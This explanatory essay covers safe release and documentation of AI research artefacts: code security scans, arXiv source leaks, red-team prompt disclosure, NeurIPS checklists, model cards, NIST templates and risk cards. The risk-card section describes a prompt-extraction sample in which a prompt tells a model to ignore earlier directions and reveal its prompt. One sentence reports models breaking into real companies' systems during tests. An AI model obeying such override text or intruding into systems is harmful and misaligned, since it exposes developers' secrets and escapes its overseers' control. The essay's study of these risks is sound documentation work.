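Many computer science conferences run artifact evaluation, in which a committee checks the code and data behind a paper and awards badges showing that the material is available, works and reproduces the paper's results. The committee aims to find out whether readers can trust the results, so it has no reason to try hostile inputs, and code that passes every check can still be unsafe to run in another setting.

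*Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani and Rossow, 2026) gives the example of a tool that identifies which version of a program a server is running. The tool inserts the server address supplied by the user into an operating system command. This is fine in a laboratory, where the researcher types the address. But if someone builds a public website on the same code, a visitor could add their own command after the address, and the website's server would run it.

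Rani and Rossow ran automatic scanners over 1,388 artefacts from four leading security conferences and got 132,431 warnings. On review, 44.8% of the warnings examined were relevant to security. This doesn't mean that 44.8% of the artefacts are dangerous, and many of the problems matter only if somebody reuses the code. However, other users had copied 71.1% of the artefacts' GitHub repositories at least once. The most widespread warning, found in 611 artefacts, was for code that loads saved data unsafely, which could let a malicious file run commands on the user's computer. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) warns that nobody has vetted submitted code and advises reviewers to run it only in an isolated environment.

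A paper's source files can also leak information. The preprint server arXiv publishes the source text of most papers alongside the finished document. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) analysed all 2.7 million papers with available source files and found hidden material in 88%. Much of it is probably harmless, such as an old figure or a note between co-authors, but they also found passwords, private keys and survey data that identified people. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of 100,000 submissions, found nearly 650 links that let anyone view or edit private files.

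Before publishing, a team can work through this list:

- Scan the code, settings, notebooks and logs for passwords and access keys. Cancel any that turn up, because deleting them from the latest version leaves them in older ones.
- Publish a fresh copy of the code without its editing history, which may contain files that the team deleted long ago.
- Remove comments, unused files and image metadata from the paper's source. Pennekamp and colleagues found that existing cleaning tools were unreliable and released their own, ALC-NG, which they say deals with 90% of the problems.
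- Open every link while logged out of all accounts, to see what a stranger would see.
- Search logs and example prompts for names, email addresses and text from real users.
- Specify the exact version of each outside software package and check those versions for known security flaws.
- Run the code on an isolated machine and write down which websites it contacts and which files it changes.
- Say which inputs the code assumes are trustworthy, and whether anyone should use it outside research.

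The team should repeat the scans on the final upload, since people often add files in the last hour before a deadline. arXiv keeps earlier versions of a paper public, so a corrected upload doesn't undo a leak.

### Text that is harmful by design

Some artefacts are dangerous because they work as intended. Red-team prompts, which testers write to make a model misbehave, help developers fix the model but also help attackers. The testers can add a warning, control access to the prompts or withhold them.

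A content warning takes almost no effort to add and helps readers who would rather not see slurs or descriptions of abuse. It doesn't stop anyone from copying a prompt that works, so it is enough only when the main harm is the distress of reading the text.

Access controls require people to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading. This deters casual misuse and gives the authors a list of people to contact if something goes wrong, although anyone with access can pass on a copy. NeurIPS allows controlled access only as an exception, when it serves the public good and uses an established procedure that is open to a large section of the public, gives quick access and will last for many years. Approving requests by email would not meet these conditions.

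Withholding the attack prompts gives the most protection, but readers then can't check the results. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the success rate for each type of attack and a few prompts that no longer work, and to let a trusted reviewer read the rest. Withheld prompts also stay out of training data, so the test stays useful for longer.

Whether to publish a jailbreak prompt should depend on how much its exact wording would help an attacker. If most people could write an equally effective prompt in an afternoon, publishing it does little harm. If a prompt gets a hosted model to help with a biological weapon, the authors should tell the developer and wait for a fix before publishing it. The case for withholding a prompt is stronger if it works on an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

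### The NeurIPS checklist and Croissant fields

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS answer a checklist with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the 15 questions used in 2024. In question 11, authors state whether the paper describes safeguards "for responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets.

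This question relies on authors to decide whether their own release is high-risk, so a team that has never thought about misuse can honestly answer "not applicable". Answering "no" to some of the questions isn't usually a reason for rejection, because NeurIPS wants to reward authors who are open about limitations. That seems right, since a harsh penalty would mostly teach people to answer "yes".

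The rules for datasets are stricter. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that every dataset submission to that track must include responsible-AI metadata in its Croissant file. Submissions that introduce no new data are exempt. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face generate the technical part of the file automatically, but authors have to add eight more fields themselves. NeurIPS (2026) lists them in its hosting guidelines:

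| Field | Name in the Croissant file | What the authors state |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | rai:dataLimitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses they advise against |
| Biases | rai:dataBiases | Known or suspected skews, and who is over- or under-represented |
| Personal or sensitive information | rai:personalSensitiveInformation | Details such as age, health, religion or political beliefs |
| Use cases | rai:dataUseCases | What the data measures, and for which uses they have evidence that it works |
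| Social impact | rai:dataSocialImpact | Likely benefits, risks of misuse and steps to reduce them |
| Synthetic data | rai:hasSyntheticData | Whether the dataset contains any |
| Source datasets | prov:wasDerivedFrom | Links to the datasets it builds on |
| Provenance activities | prov:wasGeneratedBy | How, and by whom, the data was collected, cleaned and labelled |

NeurIPS's online validator checks that a file is valid JSON (a standard text format for data), follows the Croissant format, includes all the required fields, and loads its data within a reasonable time. It can't check whether the answers are true. If the authors write "no known biases", the field counts as present whether or not they looked for any. The instructions in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* ask for more detail, such as that most annotators came from the US, the UK and Canada and had been through higher education.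 A person has to read the answer to tell the difference. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to do this and to report empty or placeholder text, which can lead to rejection without further review.

### How authors answer

The checklists that EMNLP, a language technology conference, published for its accepted papers in 2025 are good evidence of how authors fill in such forms. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. In the main track, they count 53% of authors as dismissing the potential risks of their work. When authors had to explain a "no" answer, about 45% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, at least one answer contradicted another. For example, some authors said they had used no datasets or other artefacts, then said they had documented them.

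Some of these figures probably overstate the problem. A short answer such as "We release no data" can be adequate, and a paper on grammar may not have many risks to discuss. The contradictions are harder to excuse. The authors also had good reason to be careful, because ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) had told them that their answers would be public and that misleading ones could lead to rejection.

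Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count and a form that blocks contradictory answers. Blocking contradictions is an easy improvement. A minimum word count is less promising, because a language model can quickly meet it with text that has no substance.

Automatic feedback on checklist answers has had mixed results. In 2024, Goldberg and colleagues let NeurIPS authors submit 234 papers to an assistant based on GPT-4, which compared their answers with the paper. More than 70% of the authors who completed the follow-up survey found it useful. But authors could raise their scores by inventing justifications, and the assistant ignored material behind links, so it couldn't check whether a safeguard described in the paper existed. Today's agents can open the files, as Wang and colleagues' auditor does, and could compare a claim that a dataset contains no personal data with a scan of the data.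 A reviewer can do a smaller check by reading 50 random records before accepting the claim.

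## Datasheets, model cards and how they are filled in

Developers mostly document their releases with data statements, datasheets, model cards and system cards. All four began as voluntary practices, but some laws now require documents with similar contents.

### What each format asks for

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for collections of text and speech. In a data statement, the people who built a collection explain why they chose its contents and describe the variety of language it covers, the speakers or writers, the people who labelled the data and the circumstances in which the speech or writing was produced. This helps readers judge whether a tool trained on the data will work for other speakers. If a team trained a filter for abusive messages on posts by American teenagers, labelled by American students, the moderators of a Nigerian forum could see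 from the data statement that neither group had much in common with their users.

A datasheet can document any kind of dataset. Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet listing their operating conditions. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The answers help outsiders decide whether to use the data. Gebru and colleagues also wanted the questions to make the dataset's makers stop and think, so they advised against automating the answers. The Croissant files that NeurIPS requires contain some of the same information in a machine-readable format.

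Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card mainly to show how well a model works for different people and in different conditions. Their example card for a smile detector gives separate error rates for older and younger men and women. A card also names the model's version, the uses that don't suit it and any ethical concerns. It serves developers choosing a model, and people who want to know how a model might affect them. On Hugging Face, which hosts models as well as datasets, cards usually have sections on training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and getting started, according to Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*

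System cards have no fixed format. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared documents from five leading developers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 covers attacks by outside testers, biological and cyber risks, deception, flattery and the protections around the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also includes studies of the model's internal workings and possible welfare. A document's title doesn't reliably indicate its contents. For example, xAI calls its document on Grok 4.1 a model card, although much of it covers refusals and resistance to attack. Regulators and researchers probably read these documents most thoroughly. A company that puts the same model in its own app also needs the information, but the developer tested its own filters and settings, which may differ from the app's.

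### NIST's draft templates

Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and even licences appeared under eight. These inconsistent names make it hard to compare thousands of models or notice missing information, though someone reading a single card can cope with them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to standardise these documents. In July 2026 it published a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with one template for datasets, another for models, and advice on how to fill them in. The draft applies even if the developer keeps the dataset or model private.

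The draft isn't a regulation, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule, but its vocabulary can mislead. "Shall" marks a requirement a document must meet before its authors can claim it conforms to the draft. "Should" marks advice they can ignore and still claim conformity, and "may" marks a permission.

The templates have a few broad fields. Anyone can extend them with a profile, which adapts a template to a particular setting. The draft includes two default profiles that NIST hopes will suit most organisations:

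| Field | Dataset: base template | Dataset: default profile | Model: base template | Model: default profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Sometimes required |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | – | – |
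| Design | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Authors must fill in the required fields. Any other field they include must hold only the right kind of information. If they give information that belongs in a field, they must put it there or refer to it there. Under these rules, Company X could probably write "Smile Detector 2.1, released by Company X on 3 March 2026" and truthfully claim that this conforms to the base model template. The base templates would therefore standardise where information goes more than how much authors provide, which would still help with the 97 section names.

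A profile can make a template stricter but not looser. For example, a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images would leave it optional. Authors who claim conformity have to say whether they conform to the base template or a particular profile. A certification scheme can turn a profile's recommendations into requirements.

The default profiles have dozens of subfields and are stricter about datasets than about models. A dataset's makers must include an analysis of risks and impacts if public reports have traced harm to the dataset or to similar ones. In the same situation, the profiles only recommend that a model's developer include one. A developer can conform to the default model profile with a short description, a version number for the document and, usually, a licence, without reporting any test results. Details of third-party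 evaluation, such as who did it and with what access, are optional.

Loose base templates are sensible because a student who shares a small model shouldn't face heavy documentation requirements. But the default model profile seems too lenient. A developer who knows that similar models have caused harm should have to address that risk, even if only to say that nobody has tested for it.

Some requirements also depend on what a dataset's makers know. For example, they must describe personal data only if the dataset "is known to contain" it. CommonPool's curators would have to do so now that Hong and colleagues have found passports and résumés in it, but a team that never scans its data would have nothing to report. NIST could fix this by requiring every dataset's makers to state how they looked for personal data, or that they didn't look.

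### Trade-offs in public documents

Amironesei and Dunietz want public documents to be informative, giving readers as much detail as they need, and judicious, leaving out anything irrelevant or unsuitable for the public. These aims can conflict. A detailed account of the training data helps a buyer judge a model but may expose the people in the data or help an attacker. Makers can often disclose a problem without revealing where it is. For example, CommonPool's datasheet could warn that the collection contains résumés without saying where to find them.

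A thorough document is also harder to keep up to date. If a company updates a hosted model every two weeks, it can't rewrite a long system card each time. The draft recommends splitting documents into parts that can be replaced separately and showing when the information gathered after release was last updated. A company might keep the description of the original training data and replace the test results with every update. Long documents can also overwhelm readers, and the suggested remedy of writing separate versions for different audiences creates more work for the authors.

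The draft leaves each organisation to settle these conflicts according to its own objectives. That is a problem when readers want the information the developer would rather hide. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, had asked NIST for tiered documentation and more protection for proprietary information. Tiers could work well if the public version states what the developer left out and why, and auditors receive a fuller version. Masters and colleagues ask for a similar statement about omissions in their rollout cards.

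Amironesei and Dunietz recommend writing documents throughout development and sharing the work among several people, with a "documentarian" to coordinate. This would help with the missing and scattered records that internal auditors often find. It could also improve the product, because a team that gathers information about a sensitive dataset may realise that it needs to remove more identifying details. Staff also often make decisions differently when they expect others to read about those decisions.

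### Why the draft excludes whole systems

The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so the templates don't cover other parts of the system, such as a filter that checks a chatbot's answers. Amironesei and Dunietz argue that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature and that a standard would have little literature to build on. They also report finding no principled way to include some components and leave out others.

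The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil society group, objected to this exclusion in its comments on an earlier version, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025). According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from interactions between components, and that researchers had already proposed several frameworks for documenting systems. CDT asked NIST to at least commit to covering systems later. In the July draft, NIST keeps the exclusion but describes system documentation as future work and asks reviewers how to widen the scope.

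CDT also wanted documents to distinguish between data for initial training, later fine-tuning and evaluation, and the default model profile now has fields for this. It wanted developers to disclose overlap between training and test data too, but the profile has no separate field for that.

The exclusion does little harm for open weights, because people who download a model get the architecture and parameters without the developer's filters. It is a serious gap for a hosted chatbot. If the developer reports that the chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests, readers need to know whether the model or a filter refused them. NIST could deal with much of this problem without defining a system, by requiring anyone who reports test results to list the filters and standing instructions active during the tests.

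The deadline for comments that NIST promised to consider for the next version was 16 September 2026. It plans a "subsequent (possibly final) revision", but does not appear to have published one by early December. The final text will go to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee proposes the text and the international body accepts the proposal, the usual negotiations will follow and may change it a good deal. A finished international standard is probably years away.

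### How developers fill in model cards

Model cards have become more common on Hugging Face. Liang and colleagues counted cards for 43% of its models in October 2022. By December 2025 the share was about 67% of 2.3 million models, as Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) report in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, which left more than 750,000 models without a card.

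The best-known evidence on what the cards contain is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates the release of ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues searched all 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022 for keywords that indicate each section:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
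| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers wrote mostly about how they had built a model and much less about how well it worked or where it failed. Popular models were more likely to have cards, and models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. However, most of the 100 most downloaded models lacked an evaluation section. When developers did report results, they tended to give overall scores for a test set, so readers couldn't see the differences between groups that model cards were designed to show.

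Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 had text that matched the template of an automatic model-building tool, which estimated the carbon emissions and wrote the section itself. Automation suits numbers that a computer can measure, but it works less well for the limitations section, where somebody has to think about what could go wrong.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether better cards attract more users. A Hugging Face employee who co-authored the study wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each card took about 40 minutes and came to roughly 600 words. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models that did not get a new card.

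In the second batch, of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and affected the comparison models too.

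The experiment suggests that a detailed card may bring some models more users. Download counts can't show whether the cards helped people choose well, because a card that leads a clinic to reject an unsuitable model has done its job but reduces downloads.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz, who work at NIST, looked for a similar link by comparing model cards with the agency's 2025 outline. Among 100 models with fewer than 100,000 downloads each, cards that shared more words with the outline belonged to somewhat more popular models, with a correlation of 0.33. There was no link among 39 of the most popular models. The cause of the correlation is unclear, since a well-funded team can produce both a good model and a good card. The word counts also look faulty, because they show "benchmarks", "number" and "available" appearing in none of 1.6 million cards, which can't be right.

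### The risks that developers name

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, looked specifically at risk information, using a copy of Hugging Face's cards from July 2024. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, then removed the sections that were empty or copied:

| | Cards | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
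| With a section on risks or limitations | 64,116 | 14% |
| With substantive information in it | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With risk text that isn't a copy of another card's | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates, mostly from 52,983 cards that left Hugging Face's default template unchanged. The template fills gaps with "More Information Needed". Bajcsy and Keyrouz's count has faults, but it suggests that many cards still had these gaps at the end of 2025, when "information" and "needed" were among the most common words in cards.

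Copying real risk text from the original model's card is more defensible, because a model fine-tuned for a new task keeps most of the original's faults. But fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals or add new biases, and the copied text won't cover those changes.

The 14% figure could be too low, because the search would have missed warnings under unusual headings. It is lower than the 17% that Rao and colleagues found in the 2022 cards with the same kind of search. Over those two years, developers published far more cards, but a smaller share of them covered risk, and the average length of original risk sections fell from 883 characters to 760.

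The quality of the surviving text varies. Some developers warned only that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion", which is true of every model. Others were more specific. One warning, for example, was that a model has trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which a user can address by splitting up long documents.

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the cards, and sorted them into categories. They then made the same breakdown for 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, collected in the MIT AI Risk Repository, and for 869 cases of actual harm in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports:

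| Kind of risk | Named by developers | Named by researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

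(The researchers' figure in the first row is what remains after the other five.)

Developers mostly name problems that they can see in their own tests, and these account for about half of the recorded incidents. The largest gap between developers' cards and the incidents is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents, but all kinds of malicious use together make up only 4% of the risks in the cards. For example, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars, a risk that the developer of a video model wouldn't discover by measuring image quality.

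The incident column is an imperfect benchmark. Journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a model that sorts invoices badly, and slow harms such as job losses rarely appear as a single event. Rao and colleagues therefore regard researchers' interest in social and economic harm as forward-looking rather than mistaken. The percentages also don't account for severity or how widely people use each model. The study's classifier agreed with human labels in 83% of cases, so small differences between columns mean little. The gap between 4% and 22% is too large for classifier error to explain, and developers could narrow it by reading incident reports before they write the risk section.

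### Large developers

Companies with large safety teams document their models better than most Hugging Face users, but estimates of the gap vary depending on who measures it. Besides studying section names, Mamirov and colleagues built an automatic scorer. For each of 50 models, software searched the web for information on 36 topics, and three AI agents voted on whether the developer covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Safety topics counted most toward the score. The evaluation cost less than $3 in total.

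xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most other providers scored below 60%. The largest losses were on deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points, followed by hallucinations (124) and child safety tests (116). Among the 100 Hugging Face cards, more than 90% covered architecture, computing needs and test metrics, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. These rates are far higher than those of Liang and colleagues, so the sample probably leaned towards well-known models.

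The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a much less flattering picture of the companies that develop large general-purpose models. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

| | *AI Transparency Atlas* | Transparency Index |
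|---|---|---|
| Who does the scoring | Three AI agents, by majority vote | Researchers, partly with reports from the companies |
| Main emphasis | Safety tests and dangerous capabilities | The whole supply chain, from data and computing power to effects on society |
| xAI's score | About 80% | 14 out of 100 |

xAI's two scores are compatible if the company publishes a fair amount about safety tests and little about how it builds its models or how people use them. The AI agents may also have been generous. Mamirov and colleagues don't report how closely the agents' votes matched human judgement, and Wan and colleagues, who also tried using agents to find information, still had to check every item by hand. The Index is the better guide to a company's openness as a whole, while the cheap scorer seems most useful for spotting topics that a developer has missed.

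The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but much of this may not be a real decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Still, some companies clearly became less transparent. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

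Companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They published more about safety tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, information that CDT had asked NIST to include.

Publishing weights doesn't guarantee good documentation either. IBM and AI21 Labs, which have open flagship models, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, though their open models are among the most influential. An auditor can download a model from one of these three companies, test its behaviour at length and still know little about its training data.

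### Why the model is an awkward unit for recording risk

Model cards work well for facts that stay the same however a model is used, such as its version, training data and test scores. They work less well for risks, which vary with the use. Rao and colleagues found a text-to-video model whose card listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". A film studio that needs a crowd scene would want this feature, but a criminal could use it to impersonate somebody's son on a video call. The entry doesn't specify which harm the developer had in mind, who might suffer it or how likely it is. Rao and colleagues argue that any record of a risk should at least describe the situation in which the harm might occur.

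If developers added those details to each card, thousands of cards would describe the same scam. Most developers would copy the text from somewhere else, as they already do, and the copies would stay out of date even if the original author learned that criminals had changed their methods. Risks that come from a combination of parts, such as a harmless model connected to a company's payment system, would not clearly belong in any one card.

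Model cards are still necessary, because buyers can't learn from a general description of fraud how often a particular model will help with it. It would make more sense to describe each risk once, in a shared record, and use the model card for the relevant test results. NIST's templates would allow this, since authors can fill a field with a reference to another document. Rao and colleagues regard the risk card as a recent step towards a common format, but they think it needs to be simplified and tested with its intended users.

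## What a risk card records

Derczynski and colleagues designed the risk card, a reusable record of one risk, because they considered existing tools too broad or too narrow.

Derczynski and colleagues draw on two taxonomies of harm. Laura Weidinger and colleagues divide the risks of language models into six areas, and Renee Shelby and colleagues sort the harms of algorithms into five themes. Both give a good overview, but their categories are too broad to show someone how to check a particular system. Someone checking a translation website for "disseminating false or misleading information" would still have to work out who the website might mislead, what would have to go wrong first, and what text to enter to test for it.

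Model cards are too narrow because each covers a single model. If a tester finds a way to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions and the developer notes this in the chatbot's model card, people testing other chatbots may never see it. A shared collection of risks seems feasible, because Rao and colleagues found only around 3,000 unique mentions of risks in all the model cards they studied.

Derczynski and colleagues also considered benchmarks and red-teaming. Most benchmarks measure one kind of failure and become less useful as language changes and developers learn the questions. Collections of red-team attacks cover more kinds of failure, but they often aren't sorted into categories and include far more prompts for some behaviours than others. A risk card puts sample attacks next to an account of the harm they could lead to. Anyone should be able to add or edit a card, so that universities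 and AI companies aren't the only ones deciding which risks matter.

### The fields

| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Title | A short name for the risk |
| Description | A definition clear enough to show what the risk covers and what it doesn't |
| Categorisation | Every category in published taxonomies that captures an essential part of the risk, or a statement that none fits |
| Harm types | Pairs of a group and a harm, such as "publisher–legal" |
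| Harm references | Research, real incidents or laws that show the harm |
| Actions required for harm | What has to happen, and what access somebody needs, before the text does damage |
| Sample prompt and output | An exchange, real if possible, in which a model produced the harmful text |
| Notes | Anything else useful, such as relevant datasets |

The categorisation field lets an auditor find all the cards on a topic such as privacy. Filling it in takes work because taxonomies divide up risks differently. IBM now publishes software that links entries across several taxonomies. In the *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, the entry for toxic output has two close matches among NIST's risks but no exact match.

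The field for required actions is probably the most useful, because it separates text that hurts people when they read it from text that is harmless until somebody does something with it. For example, a hundred invented comments in favour of a new airport do harm only when someone, such as a lobbying firm, posts them under a hundred different names. Derczynski and colleagues ask writers to describe the required actions in general terms, without naming particular technologies or groups, so that the card works for many applications.

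Despite its name, a risk card describes a hazard and the harms that could follow from it, with no field for likelihood or severity. This omission is sensible because an auditor has to estimate the size of the risk separately for each deployment.

### Who can be harmed, and how

Derczynski and colleagues list five groups:

- **Model providers**, who give others access to a model and may lose their reputation if they misdescribe what it can do.
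- **Developers**, who come across harmful text in their work and may store it on hardware they are responsible for.
- **Text consumers**, who read the output, whether on the original screen or in a screenshot on social media.
- **Publishers**, who share the output.
- **External groups**, the people the text is about.

External groups are especially vulnerable because they have no say in what the model writes and may not know that the text exists. If a chatbot falsely accuses a dentist of malpractice, the dentist may notice only that fewer patients are calling.

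Five of the six types of harm come from Shelby and colleagues. Derczynski and colleagues added legal harm.

| Type of harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping a group or leaving it out | Stories in which every nurse is a woman |
| Allocative | Unjust distribution of money or opportunities | A CV summary that costs an applicant an interview |
| Quality of service | Worse performance for people because of their identity | A helpline chatbot that misreads a regional dialect |
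| Inter- and intrapersonal | Damage to relationships, privacy or well-being | Messages written for a campaign of harassment |
| Social and societal | Effects that build up over many interactions | False election news on a large scale |
| Legal | Text that is illegal to produce or own in some places | Written child sexual abuse material |

### Two example cards

The paper includes cards on hate speech and on prompt extraction, in which a user gets a model to reveal the instructions its developer gave it.

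| Field | Prompt extraction | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A model reveals proprietary information about its prompt or configuration | Derogatory speech towards or about a group defined by an identity characteristic |
| Categorisation | Inferring private information (Weidinger); information harms (Shelby) | Toxic language (Weidinger); stereotyping (Shelby) |
| Harm types | Developer: social and financial; provider: legal | Reader: psychological; external group: social; publisher: legal |
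| Harm references | A blog post and a tweet | A list of places where hate speech is illegal, and three academic works |
| Actions required for harm | An outsider extracts the information, realises what it is and acts on it | None for the reader or the group; the publisher is at risk after publishing it without disavowing it |
| Sample | The prompt tells the model to ignore its earlier directions and return the first 50 words of its prompt, and the model does so | The prompt is most of a sentence generalising about Black people, and the model completes it with a stereotype about effort |
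| Notes | Blank | A survey of datasets |

Suppose a start-up sells a tutoring chatbot whose main asset is a long set of hidden instructions. A student who extracts them by accident and closes the window does no damage. To cause harm, a rival who extracts them must recognise that they are genuine, since a model can invent plausible instructions, and then copy them. An auditor can therefore ask how much a rival would gain from the real text. If the instructions amount to "be polite and answer in English", the risk is negligible even if extraction always works.

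Hate speech, by contrast, can harm the reader and the group it targets through the text itself, so the developer has no later step at which to intervene. Only the publisher's legal risk depends on a further action. The two cards therefore suggest different safeguards. A developer can keep secrets out of a prompt, but has to stop the model from writing hate speech or filter it out before it reaches the reader.

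Both cards also have faults that a second editor might have caught. The prompt extraction card needs evidence of harm, but according to a footnote in the paper, no valuable intellectual property leaked in the case described in the cited blog post. The card's category is also doubtful, because the model in the sample leaks its instructions rather than inferring anything, and Weidinger and colleagues have another category for leaks of sensitive information. The hate speech card lists its Shelby category as stereotyping, while the paper's text has demeaning social groups. Both apply, and by the paper's own rule the card should list both. An auditor who searched only for "demeaning" would miss the most obvious card.

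The harm labels "financial" and "psychological" are also not on the list of six. "Social" is close to "social and societal", but on the prompt extraction card it means a developer's loss of reputation, not an effect on society. These mistakes are easy to fix, but they undermine the purpose of a fixed vocabulary, which is to let people find and compare cards.

### When not to write a card

Some risks in the literature are too vague for a card. Derczynski and colleagues give "toxicity" as an example of a definition that is too broad. They also see no need for a card in two cases:

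- The risk might apply, but there is no clear evidence of harm.
- An existing card already covers the risk adequately, either as the same risk or as part of a larger one.

Risk cards may overlap somewhat. Two cards can describe the same harm from different points of view, so that people can argue about it and perhaps reach agreement. A general card on hate speech can exist alongside a narrower one on misogyny if some deployments need the detail. Editors can also mark an old card as obsolete and write a replacement.

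The evidence rule keeps the collection credible, but applied strictly it would exclude any harm that hasn't happened yet. Derczynski and colleagues relax the rule by accepting a realistic scenario in place of a citation, and they encourage peer-reviewed evidence without requiring it. This flexibility matters more now than in 2023. Before Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, a card on that risk would have been worth writing, but it would probably have had to rely on a scenario.

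### Why the samples don't name the model

Derczynski and colleagues recommend leaving the model's name out of a risk card's sample outputs. Models change quickly, so a sample from one version soon stops being representative, and a reader might wrongly conclude that only the named model has the problem or that that model still has it. Omitting the name also makes the card slightly less useful to someone looking for a model to attack.

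The paper isn't consistent about leaving out model details, since its outline of the format includes a line for "model details applicable for the prompt". Leaving them out also gives little protection against attackers, because the paper names the four models behind all the samples in its own collection. The better reason is that a card is meant to outlast any one model, and the exact version belongs in the report of a particular audit. Dating each sample would still help, so that readers know how old the attack is.

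### The starter set

To give people a starting point, Derczynski and colleagues collected names and descriptions of risks from 13 publications and merged similar ones. The resulting list has 72 entries, including bad medical advice, phishing, Holocaust denial, deadnaming (using a name that a person has rejected) and an overly casual tone. Only risks with a documentable harm became cards. The team then produced sample outputs with two OpenAI models, one from EleutherAI and one from Cohere.

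The cards are only in English, and harmful language varies so much between languages that translating them wouldn't be enough. The sample outputs come from models from 2022 and early 2023, which mostly wrote text. The list includes instructions for making cyber weapons, for example, but nothing about an agent that carries out a cyberattack itself. It also has no entries for lost jobs or energy use, although both taxonomies have categories for such harms.

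Parts of the list look unfinished. Two entries have no source, and the definition of "illegal statements" is circular ("utterances that are illegal"). The description of radicalisation still contains the words "careful careful", which seem to be a note between colleagues.

Nobody owns a risk the way a company owns its model, so nobody has an obvious duty to keep a card up to date. Derczynski and colleagues put the cards in a public GitHub repository and waived their rights over them, but acknowledged that the collection would need momentum to grow. It doesn't seem to have gained much. An index of open-source projects that last checked the repository, *Language Model Risk Cards* (leondz, 2022), in March 2025 shows no changes after May 2024, 30 stars (users' bookmarks), eight copies and no open issues. The lack of open issues is a bad sign because the collection was supposed to evolve through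 public debate.

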